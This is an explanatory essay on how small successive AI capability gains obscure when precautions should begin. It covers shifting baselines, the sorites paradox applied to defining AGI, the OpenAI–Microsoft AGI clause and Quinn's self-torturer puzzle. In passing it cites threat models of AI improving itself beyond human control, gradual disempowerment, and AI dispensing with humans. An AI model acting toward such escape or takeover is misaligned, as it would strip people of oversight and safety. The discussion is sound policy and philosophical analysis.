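# Incremental Capability Gains and the Missing Point of Departure in AI Development

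## The argument from small steps

The argument from small steps is that each new artificial intelligence (AI) model improves only modestly on the one before it, so no single release changes the situation, and therefore the whole series has not changed it either. Some people find this reasoning reassuring, but it can also be reversed to produce alarm. It matters for policy because companies and governments have to decide when AI needs stronger precautions than ordinary software, and a long run of small steps offers no obvious point at which to start them.

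### Frontier models and their predecessors

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at its release. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write, program, answer questions and operate other software. One current example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presented as its new frontier model on November 17, 2026, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The label is relative, so a model loses it once others pass it.

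Companies now release frontier models much more often than they did in 2023. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted 67 flagship releases from seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Much of that fall reflects new companies entering the field, but individual companies sped up too. OpenAI's average gap shrank from 103 days in 2024 to 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's shrank from 116 to 29. Segreto attributes part of the change to companies' habit of shipping improvements in smaller increments, where they used to save them for an annual flagship. The size of a step therefore depends partly on how a company divides its progress into releases, since it can deliver the same year's progress in one large release or ten small ones.

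Almost everyone judges a new model against the last one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, then GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and then GPT-6.2 Astra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, highlighted GPT-6.2 Astra's score on a test of multi-step professional work, which was 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra's at less than a third of the cost. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, noted that the new model cost 80% as much as the old one, and set its drawings of a pelican on a bicycle beside those of earlier Astra and Sol models.

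There are good reasons for the habit. A customer has to choose among the models on sale this month, and a model from 2023 is not a serious candidate. Researchers also replace a test with a harder one once models score close to the maximum, which is why Segreto considers comparisons across years nearly meaningless.

A baseline is the reference point for a comparison. A shifting baseline moves with the thing being measured, which hides the total change, while a fixed baseline stays tied to a stated date or condition. Suppose a tenant pays $1,000 a month and the landlord raises the rent by 5% every year. After ten years the rent is about $1,629, which is $78 more than the previous year's rent and $629 more than the first year's. Both figures are correct, but a tenant who looks only at the $78 will underestimate the effect on the household budget.

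Ideas of intelligence can shift in the same way. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people change what they count as "real intelligence" whenever machines reach an ability that once seemed uniquely human. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* sums up this view as raising the bar each time AI clears it.

### Why a point of departure matters

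In a policy dispute, whoever proposes to change the status quo usually has to justify the change. No experiment could show this convention to be right or wrong, but it matters because the side that has to prove its case tends to lose when the evidence is thin. So people argue over which side is proposing the change. If AI development is the status quo, a government that wants to slow it must first show that the development is dangerous. If AI development is a break with the status quo, the companies must first show that it is safe, as bridge builders and toy makers must. The point of departure is the moment when AI development stops counting as a continuation of the status quo, at which the burden of proof would pass from the critics to the developers.

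Part of the difficulty is that "status quo" can mean a level or a trend. Halting development would keep the current models but break the trend, while continuing would preserve the trend but replace the models every few weeks. Each side can therefore sincerely claim to want things to go on as they are.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes two opposing views of AI's place in history. The first is that AI continues a line of general-purpose technologies that includes steam engines, electricity and computing, and that societies will absorb it as they absorbed those. The second is that AI breaks with this history, because AI systems could improve themselves in feedback loops that escape human control. The paper combines the two views, concluding that institutions can govern AI's typical effects but that its extreme risks may have no precedent.

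Even people close to the technology disagree about whether the moment has come. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and described progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point at which AI surpasses humans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, put this to the analyst Brian Jackson, who disagreed, saying that an AI system would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that none had. Altman expects the transformation to begin while daily life still looks normal, in which case almost any new ability could count as the sign that it has arrived.

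Even if people agreed on who must justify their position, they could still disagree about how much justification is enough. Some of the strongest opponents of building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, accept that they have a case to make. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, disclaims any demand for mathematical proof of safety and bases its case on the claim that the danger is extreme. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that confidence in safety has to constrain the scaling of AI systems, which places the duty of justification on developers, including OpenAI.

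### The argument in two directions

People rarely spell the argument out. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that 76% depended on at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. The argument from small steps depends on a premise that is easy to leave unstated. Written out in full, with OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 of 2019 as the early model, the reassuring version runs:

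1. GPT-2 called for no special caution.
2. If a model calls for no special caution, then a model only slightly more capable calls for none either.
3. Each frontier model since GPT-2 has been only slightly more capable than the one before it.
4. Therefore today's frontier models call for no special caution.

Several well-known statements lean towards this conclusion without reaching it. In August 2025 David Sacks, whom Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) identified as White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". In the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted, he argued that no model had taken off and left the others behind, and that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking each other. This counts only against the forecast of a sudden runaway leader, and Sacks allowed that the situation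 could change. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, went further in one of the interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, concluding that catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual, iterative development can manage them. But he also relied on other premises, including that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs.

OpenAI's position is harder to classify. In 2019 the company at first withheld GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. Its early 2025 post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, attributed that decision to its former belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability) would arrive in one discontinuous moment. The company now regarded the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness" and described its earlier approach as "outsized caution". It concluded that developers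 should learn from each model how to make the next one safe, but it also accepted that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at the company, accused it of rewriting its history. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objected to OpenAI's conclusion, arguing that when a technology grows exponentially, people who take past harmlessness as assurance about the future will respond too late.

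The alarming version starts from the other end of the series:

1. Today's frontier models call for special caution.
2. If a model calls for special caution, then a model only slightly less capable calls for it too.
3. Each frontier model since GPT-2 has been only slightly more capable than the one before it.
4. Therefore GPT-2 already called for special caution, and the danger was present from the start.

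Someone already alarmed about AI may take this conclusion to show that developers should have stopped in 2019. A sceptic may find it so absurd that it discredits the worry about today's models.

The second premise is the same claim in both lists, though it is worded differently. Number the models in order of release and let C(*n*) stand for "model *n* calls for special caution". The reassuring premise is that if not C(*n*), then not C(*n*+1). The alarming premise is that if C(*n*+1), then C(*n*). Each is the contrapositive of the other, so they are true or false together. Both rule out only one possibility, that a model calls for special caution when the one just before it does not. The two arguments also share the premise about small steps, and they reach opposite conclusions only because one starts with a verdict on GPT-2 and the other with a verdict on the newest model.

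The shared premise looks faulty because the same reasoning leads to false conclusions elsewhere. A tenant who can afford a given rent can surely afford one dollar more, and repeating that step implies that the tenant can afford any rent at all. But rejecting the premise is uncomfortable. Anyone who rejects it, while holding that GPT-2 was harmless and that some later model is not, has to accept that the verdict changes between two successive models, which may differ by five points on a test. Philosophers call this the sorites, or heap, paradox, after the heap of sand that still seems to be a heap whenever it loses a single grain.

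The third premise is also open to challenge, on factual grounds. Pachocki writes of capability "jumps" and expects more of them, as large as those of the past three years or larger. Determining whether the steps since GPT-2 were small requires examining the release record.

### Gradual, unnoticed and without a boundary

People who call AI progress gradual may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another.

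People who make this argument may mean that capability rises in small steps. That is a claim about the models that measurement can settle. It doesn't imply anything about how far the steps lead or how quickly they come. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI and each step comes only a little faster than the last. Such growth could still become so rapid that it would look like a sudden break to an onlooker. Gradual progress is not necessarily harmless, either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on existential risks from incremental AI development, cites a hypothesis that minor AI-related damage to economic and political structures builds up until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

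Alternatively, they may be making a claim about people, that nobody notices the change. Creeping normality is the acceptance of a large change because it arrives in small increments. For example, a tenant who would have refused a rent of $1,629 in the first year agrees to it in the eleventh. But people can notice gradual change. OpenAI holds nearly the opposite view, that steady improvement gives society a chance to engage with the technology and adapt to it. In Altman's view, each new ability amazes people and then becomes routine. People can also miss large changes for reasons unrelated to small steps. Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, argued that most people had missed big gains in graduate-level science and programming because they do not do that kind of work.

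The remaining claim, that gradual change has no boundary anyone could use for making decisions, does not follow from either of the others. Children mature gradually, yet electoral law in many countries uses the eighteenth birthday as a boundary without much trouble. The tenant can likewise decide to move out once the rent passes $1,500, although $1,501 is hardly more difficult to pay than $1,499. A capability threshold is such a line for AI, a level of ability stated in advance at which stronger safeguards or other duties begin. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of frontier models most often express the risk they are willing to accept through these thresholds. Ability is much harder to measure than rent, so the comparison shows only that gradual change does not by itself rule out a usable line.

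Drawing a line also requires deciding what to measure, which again raises the choice of baseline. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline, as opposed to the total risk. In the tenant's case, marginal risk corresponds to this year's increase and total risk to the whole monthly bill. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines in use for AI, including human performance, the models available at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines by whether they include the riskiest AI models already available, and warns that if they do, every new model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A developer who approves a model because it adds little to the risk of the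 last one is using the second premise of the reassuring argument as a working rule.

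## The heap paradox and the question of when a model counts as AGI

Philosophers usually credit the sorites paradox to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. In its traditional form, one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make one, so no number of grains does. Like the argument from small steps, it also works in reverse. Removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so even one grain is a heap.

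### The formal version

Let F be a property and number the items in a series from 1 to *N*. The paradox then has three lines:

1. F(1).
2. For every *n*, if F(*n*) then F(*n*+1).
3. Therefore F(*N*).

The heap paradox uses ordinary mathematical induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a series must meet three conditions to produce the paradox for a predicate F. The items must be ordered along a dimension that determines whether F applies, neighbouring items must differ only slightly, and F must be true of the first item and false of the last.

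Imagine a series of 201 AI models. Model 1 has the abilities of GPT-2. Model 201 can do everything a well-educated adult can do at a computer, and does it better. Each model in between is slightly more capable than the one before. Let F(*n*) mean "model *n* is not yet AGI". F(1) is clearly true. It is hard to believe that one small improvement could turn a system that is not AGI into one that is, so it also seems true that if F(*n*) holds, F(*n* + 1) does too. Applying this step 200 times leads to the conclusion that model 201 is not yet AGI, although nobody could say what it still lacks.

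The logician George Boolos pointed out that the second line should look suspicious from the start. It implies that if model 1 is not yet AGI then model 2 is not, which sounds fine, but it also implies that if model 1 is not yet AGI then model 201 is not, which sounds absurd. Rejecting the line is also difficult. If model 1 is not AGI and model 201 is, then in ordinary logic some model in the series must be the first AGI, yet there seems to be no point in the series where that change could happen.

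More testing can resolve only some of the uncertainty about whether a model is AGI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a better method of inquiry could settle, from absolute ones, which no method could. A trial will settle a disagreement about whether model 110 can keep a company's accounts. But if two people know everything the model can do and still cannot say whether it is AGI, their uncertainty comes from the vagueness of the term, and another benchmark will not remove it.

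### Four responses

Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson accept that there is a sharp line. They hold that some model, perhaps model 112, is the last that is not yet AGI, and that model 113 is AGI, but that nobody can find out where the change falls. Williamson argues that the way speakers use a word fixes its boundary, but that nobody could survey all of that use or work out how it fixes the boundary. He also argues that knowledge needs a margin for error. An examiner who judges that model 112 is not yet AGI is right, but only by luck, because the examiner would probably have said the same of model 113. Epistemicism keeps classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false, but it implies that millions of uncoordinated speakers have somehow picked out one model from 201. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even epistemicists find this counterintuitive.

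Supervaluationists think speakers never settled where the boundary of "AGI" lies. They count a statement as true if it holds on every way of making the word precise that fits existing usage. Suppose usage permits placing the first AGI anywhere from model 81 to model 140. Then "model 60 is not yet AGI" is true, because it holds wherever the line is drawn. "Model 100 is not yet AGI" is neither true nor false, because it holds on some permitted placements and fails on others. "Some model in the series is the first AGI" is true, because it holds on every permitted placement. But no statement that names a particular model as the first AGI is true, because none holds on all of them. Critics find it strange that "there is a first one" can be true when no particular candidate makes it true.

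Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. Suppose "model 1 is not yet AGI" is true to degree 1, and the degree falls by 0.005 with each model, reaching 0 at model 201. In the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, which many degree theorists use, a conditional whose second half is less true than its first falls short of full truth by the difference. "If model 50 is not yet AGI, then model 51 is not yet AGI" is therefore true to degree 1 − 0.005 = 0.995, as are the other 199 conditionals. A statement that close to full truth is easy to accept. But the shortfalls add up to 200 × 0.005 = 1, which is enough to take the argument from a completely true premise about model 1 to a completely false conclusion about model 201.

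This account convincingly explains why the argument from small steps persuades people, since each step is nearly right. But it is unclear what it means for a claim to be true to degree 0.995, or what would justify that figure over 0.994. Critics also deny that all cases can be ranked on one scale. If two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, there may be no answer to which is redder. Similarly, there may be no answer to which of two models is closer to AGI if one is better at mathematics and the other at remembering.

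Contextualists look at what happens to a person who works through the series. An examiner might say "not yet AGI" to one model after another and then, at model 113, say "AGI". Diana Raffman hypothesizes that this switch also changes the examiner's view of the models just before it, so that the examiner, asked again about model 112, now calls it AGI too. The verdict has changed, but the examiner never treats two neighbours differently at any one moment. Raffman concludes that the second line of the paradox is false, and that people accept it because they confuse it with the true claim that two neighbouring models deserve the same verdict when someone judges them as a pair. The usual objection is that this explains the psychology of examiners but does not resolve the original puzzle, which is about the series itself.

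### Higher-order vagueness and the continuum fallacy

Adding a middle category, such as "borderline AGI" for models 81 to 140, raises the same question again, since someone can ask why model 81 is borderline when model 80 is not. In practice, anyone who adds such a category to avoid a dispute over where AGI begins should expect disputes over both of the category's boundaries. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, meaning that "borderline" has borderline cases of its own. Twilight separates day from night, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. The problem affects supervaluationists, who need a limit to the permitted placings of the line, and arguably degree theorists, who need a last model for which "not yet AGI" is completely true. Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, deny that higher-order vagueness exists.

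The continuum fallacy is the inference that two things are not really different because no sharp boundary separates them. Examples are arguing that AGI is an empty idea because nobody can name the first model that qualifies, or that the newest models are no different from GPT-2 because no release marked the change. The inference fails under all four responses, since each implies that model 1 is not AGI and model 201 is. They differ only on the models in between. A more drastic option is to accept the paradox and conclude that vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing, but that conclusion would cover "heap" and "bald" as well as "AGI".

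People can stipulate a line whichever of the four responses they accept. A speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it, but a legislature can introduce that more precise notion for its own purposes. The sensible questions about the new notion are whether it is simple, whether it is useful and how far it departs from ordinary usage. The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks are also stipulated lines. It is a separate question whether people have good reason to stick to such a line when one more step past it looks harmless.

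### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, the commercial relationship between OpenAI and Microsoft depended in part on when AGI would arrive. Willison (2026) traces the wording of this arrangement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, starting in July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The deal was to exclude AGI itself, which OpenAI's charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Both "highly" and "most" are vague, and the charter did not specify which humans the systems had to outperform.

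At first, the decision belonged to OpenAI, whose description of its own structure stated, "The board determines when we've attained AGI" (quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*). Declaring AGI would have cut Microsoft off from the new technology. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, on the strength of a single high-performing model (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). The worry was reasonable because OpenAI had an interest in the answer, and Microsoft would have found it hard to prove the declaration wrong for any borderline model.

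The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relayed a report that, under a 2023 agreement, a system would count as AGI only if it met the charter's definition and also generated maximum returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. Returns are easier to measure than intelligence, so this threshold was easier to apply, but it was far from what people ordinarily mean by AGI. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a system could have outperformed most workers for years without qualifying. The figure came from what the investors were due. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court three years later, set a target return of $92 billion.

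In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products now lasted through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, so they no longer depended on when AGI was reached.

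Nolan judged the panel a win for Microsoft, and it did address the conflict of interest, but it did less to address the vagueness of "AGI". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. Independence also would not help experts settle an absolute borderline case, even if they knew all the facts about the model.

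The panel arrangement lasted six months. On February 27, 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. On April 27 they amended the deal again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone. The revenue share was still running at that point, so no panel had verified AGI.

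Dates and a dollar cap gave both companies the certainty that the word "AGI" could not. They also removed the link to capability, which had been the clause's purpose. If OpenAI built an undisputed AGI in 2027, Microsoft's licence would still cover it.

Lawyers also hardly discussed AGI directly in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026, The Information reported, although AGI was central to the charitable mission that Musk accused the company of betraying. The judge told the jury that the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

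### Defining AGI by a score

Researchers who want to measure progress towards AGI cannot easily drop the term. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results, and adapts human tests for AI systems. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

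| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This is a fixed baseline, which comparisons between successive models lack. Many models have come out since GPT-5, and anyone can test them against the same adult. The pass mark is also about as strict as it could be, since a model that scored 98 points would still not be AGI.

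*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objected to weighting the domains equally. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage would earn 9 points from the two domains, although a system that cannot retain anything new may not be generally intelligent at all. A model with no long-term storage can score at most 90 points, so it cannot pass, but a score of 90 would make it look close to AGI even though it lacks something that may be essential.

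*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits this approach with stating exactly whom the machine has to match. It also notes that the theory of intelligence originated independently, but the choice of tests, weights and pass mark did not, and asks for those choices to be disclosed. The definition also leaves open whether a system only has to perform well when prompted or must act on its own initiative.

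In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed grading AI systems on several levels instead of drawing a single line for AGI. The levels, described in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, run from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". Across a wide range of non-physical tasks, a competent AGI has to beat the median skilled human and an expert one the 90th percentile. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reports that the proposal's 2025 update still placed AI at "emerging". The grades are more informative than a yes or no, but the proposal did not specify which tasks to use or how many make a system general, so people can dispute the boundary of each grade just as they dispute the boundary of AGI.

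### AGI as a cloud

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares the approach to AGI to a hike up a mountain with a cloud around its top. In the retelling by Brain Lenses' *Ord Clouds*, the cloud has a clear edge when seen from the valley, but as the hikers climb, they notice a faint haze that thickens, and they never reach a point where they plainly enter the cloud. *AGI is Here* uses the same analogy and adds that "Which way is my house?" is a good question from across the city but useless once you are in the yard. Sam Altman moved towards the same view in 2024, when he said in an interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

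Toner, a writer on AI policy, also calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", but she means a cloud of rival definitions. They differ on whether AI must match humans or exceed them, whether all tasks count or only cognitive ones, and whether the test is economic value or efficient learning. These differences matter because AI abilities are jagged, meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others, so AI could meet one definition years before it meets another. Toner judges that today's best systems are already inside the cloud, which is why some serious people can say AGI has arrived while others put it a decade or more away.

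Much of this confusion is ambiguity, which is easier to fix than vagueness. Speakers can remove the ambiguity by saying which definition they mean, but borderline cases may remain. For example, the writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, replied that it did not meet that definition because it could not yet do some useful cognitive jobs, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

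Jaggedness also complicates the paradox, which requires items that can be ranked along one dimension, as the 201 imaginary models can but real models cannot. A new model may be better than an older one at programming but no better at memory, so which of the two is closer to AGI can depend on the definition.

Toner advises dropping the term "AGI" and instead naming the milestone that matters and why it matters. Her candidates include fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI that no longer needs humans for energy or chips and so could dispense with them. These milestones also have borderline cases, since "fully automated" is not perfectly precise. But someone who has said why a milestone matters can use that reason to decide where to draw a useful line, which the term "AGI" alone does not allow. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific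 American that the definition of AGI could also change how government policies that mention it apply.

### The claim that the line is behind us

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) does not name a date or a model. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conceded that general intelligence has no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They argued that people can still recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however well they calculate. They grouped current language models with humans and argued that the lack of an exact boundary does not count against this.

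Chen and colleagues presented evidence in three tiers, which Johnson describes in an account for their university. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, where GPT-4.5 had passed for human 73% of the time in one Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues argued that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly every human. They also denied that general intelligence requires perfection, a body or goals of one's own.

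The writer Robin Sloan agrees that AGI is here. "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know", Sloan wrote in a passage that Willison (2026) reprinted in January. This closely matches the epistemicist view that a sharp boundary exists but we can't know where it is. In *Winter Garden*, however, Sloan dates the moment to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, and compares passing it to crossing into another state without noticing the sign.

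Several critics accused Chen and colleagues of changing the definition. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, observed that they defined AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismissed the demand for bodily skills as bias towards humans, although their own definition used humans as the standard. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argued that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on known tests are weak evidence of it. Part of their case relies on what models could not do at the time, such as reasoning over long tasks, and would no longer hold if better models could do those things, but the charge of redefinition does not depend on what models can do.

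Another commenter, Will Conner, thought Chen and colleagues dealt with autonomy too quickly. He argued that if general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations, then a system that acts only when prompted lacks it, however good its answers are. They had replied that an oracle that speaks only when asked could still be intelligent, but Conner objected that this asserts the point in dispute.

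The deepest disagreement is over whether behaviour can show that a model is AGI. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traced the Nature argument to functionalism, a theory of mind based on what a system does. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people withheld judgement while the models still gave confident verdicts. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects more generally that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its answers. Chen and colleagues think it fair to judge machines as people judge each other, by what they say and do. A sharper threshold would not resolve this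 dispute, because Maudlin's table would pass whatever the passing score.

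## The self-torturer: when each step seems worth taking and the whole does not

The heap paradox is about how to classify things, and someone faced with a borderline case can decline to classify it. The American philosopher Warren Quinn devised a puzzle with steps just as small, but in which a person must choose what to do at each step.

### Quinn's device

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a portable medical device that passes an electric current through its wearer's body. The dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000. At the start of each week the wearer may try and compare any settings, and then the dial returns to its previous position. The wearer can then either leave it there or advance it by one setting in return for $10,000, and can never turn it back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, but settings far apart feel very different, and the highest are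 agonising.

Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, call the wearer Alice. At setting *n* she has received $10,000 × *n*, so at setting 300 she has $3,000,000. At 301 she would have $3,010,000 and feel no worse, so she prefers 301. She has the same reason to advance at each of the 1,000 steps. If she always advances, after a little over 19 years she has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to switch the device off. White (2015) notes in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that the pain need not be extreme at any one moment for this to be true, because it lasts for the rest of her life.

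Alice therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on, up to 1,000 to 999, but she also prefers 0 to 1,000. The standard theory of rational choice rules out such cyclic preferences because it requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. But Quinn thought that Alice's preferences were reasonable and that the theory needed revising.

The theories of vagueness that philosophers apply to heaps do not tell Alice what to do. An examiner who cannot decide whether model 112 is AGI can call it borderline, but Alice must either turn the dial or forgo $10,000, even if she cannot decide whether setting 112 is too high. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, calls this kind of problem a practical sorites. He gives the example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn by nightfall. A single stone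 never seems to make the difference between a cairn and a few loose rocks, so the shepherd always has a reason to start a little later, and never starts.

### Can every step be harmless?

Suppose that a number V(*n*) measures how good Alice's combination of pain and money is at setting *n*. The change over the whole series is then the sum of the changes at each step:

V(1000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1000) − V(999)]

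If the end is worse than the start, the left side is negative, so at least one of the 1,000 steps on the right must make Alice worse off. Anyone who says every step is an improvement has to deny that any such number exists.

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argued that Quinn was wrong about the individual steps. They imagined the wearer describing the pain at each setting many times, in varying order, and recording the answers. "Slightly painful" might make up 96.3% of the entries at one setting and 96% at the next, with "moderately painful" making up the rest. Since the records for 0 and 1,000 differ greatly, some neighbouring records must differ too, and a sensible wearer would treat such a difference as evidence that the higher setting is slightly more painful.

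Voorhoeve and Binmore think the original description contradicts itself. If two settings feel the same whenever their records match, and all neighbours feel the same, then setting 1 is as painless as setting 0, setting 2 is as painless as setting 1, and so on, so setting 1,000 does not hurt at all. They accept that Alice might be unable to tell any two neighbours apart when she compares only those two, because what she felt a moment ago can affect what she feels now, or because her memory blends the two, but it does not follow that she would feel no change anywhere on the way up.

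This is a good answer to the strict version of the puzzle, but it doesn't resolve a looser version. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, point out that most people would accept a slight, noticeable increase in pain for a large enough sum, but would refuse any sum for a lifetime of agony. They also describe a case in which no step is worse than any other. Suppose each cigarette carries an independent chance of causing cancer, say one in a thousand. A person who smokes 1,000 cigarettes then has about a 63% chance of cancer, but the thousandth cigarette is no more dangerous than the first. A smoker with stable preferences who weighs each cigarette separately will therefore smoke all of them or none. Yet smoking a few and then quitting seems sensible.

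Voorhoeve and Binmore explain the looser version by a shortcut people use to compare options that differ in more than one respect. If the options are nearly alike in one respect, people ignore it and decide on the other. Alice sees that the pain at 300 and 301 is similar but the money is not, so she decides on the money, as she does at every step. When she compares 0 with 1,000, the pain she ignored at each step decides her choice. The psychologist Amos Tversky produced cyclic choices in experiments by arranging options this way, and his subjects typically thought they had made a mistake once they learned what they had done.

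As a remedy, Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest comparing every setting with setting 0. Alice might need $60,000 to give up the chance of moving from 0 to 11, where she would have $110,000 and hardly any discomfort. She might pay $50,000 to avoid moving from 0 to 749, despite the $7.49 million she would have there. Setting 11 is then better for her than setting 749. The method replaces the shortcut's shifting baseline with a fixed one and gives each setting a single figure, so the resulting order cannot be cyclic.

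### Is it the heap paradox again?

Elson thinks it is, and that orthodox theory can handle it. He invents exact preferences for Alice, in which each payment is worth 5 units and the badness of the pain grows by about a third with each setting. Her net gain is then 31.9 units at setting 9, 32.5 at setting 10 and 31.7 at setting 11, and by setting 16 she is worse off than when she started. She should stop at 10, because the next step would bring 5 units of money and nearly 6 of pain. Real preferences are less exact, so the peak becomes a blurred zone, but at least one step within it is still not an improvement. Elson advises stopping anywhere in the zone, because the best setting is in there, even though Alice cannot be sure which one it is.

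Asgeirsson disagrees in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*. In the heap paradox, people have direct grounds for the early verdicts ("this is not a heap") and reach the later ones only by repeating the inference. In Quinn's puzzle, Alice can check each step on its own, even the last, and find that it brings $10,000 more and no extra pain. Rejecting a step would therefore mean changing the puzzle's assumptions.

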